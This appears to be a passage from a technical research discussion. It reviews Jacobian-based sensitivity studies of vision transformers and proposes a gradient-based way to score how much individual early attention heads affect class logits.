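Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated average Jacobians from the patch tokens to the final class token in 19 ViTs trained on ImageNet. Adding a class's direction to every patch token, scaled to a typical patch token's length, raised that class's logit by an average of 13.5 points relative to the other classes. However, they made these changes about three quarters of the way through the networks or later, and they did not score individual heads.

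Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured how strongly the final class token of a 12-layer DINOv2 responds to changes in the patch tokens just after the first layer. Only 64 of the 384 directions accounted for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. Keeping just those directions raised the correlation between feature distances and human ratings of image distortions from 0.784 to 0.850. A first-layer head's output vector may therefore be long and still have little influence on the final class token if it lies mostly in the other 320 directions.

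Saini and colleagues averaged the squared response, so effects of opposite sign on different images don't cancel. But squaring also discards the sign, so the result can't show whether a change favours "cat" or "dog". They wanted to measure how different two images look, not to attribute predictions to heads.

The lens also works on image tokens inside a language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that, in a picture of a dog on grass, the lens decoded the dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12 of GLM-5.2, while the logit lens did so only in the middle layers. These are layers of the language model that receives the image, so the result does not concern early heads in a vision transformer.

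Scoring such heads would not require an average over images. For a single photograph, a researcher could compute the slope $g_p$ of the logit difference with respect to each token $p$ just after the head's attention step, and then calculate

$$\sum_p g_p \cdot (a_p - a_{p,\text{avg}})$$

where $a_p$ is the vector the head adds at that token and $a_{p,\text{avg}}$ is its average there over many images. This estimates the margin that mean ablation would remove, including every indirect path. Subtracting the direct score of the same difference would leave an estimate of the indirect effect. The estimate still assumes that the network responds linearly, which may be why the gradient-based method did so much worse than actual replacement in the circuit experiments by Żukowska and colleagues. Ablating a sample of the early heads would show how far to trust it.
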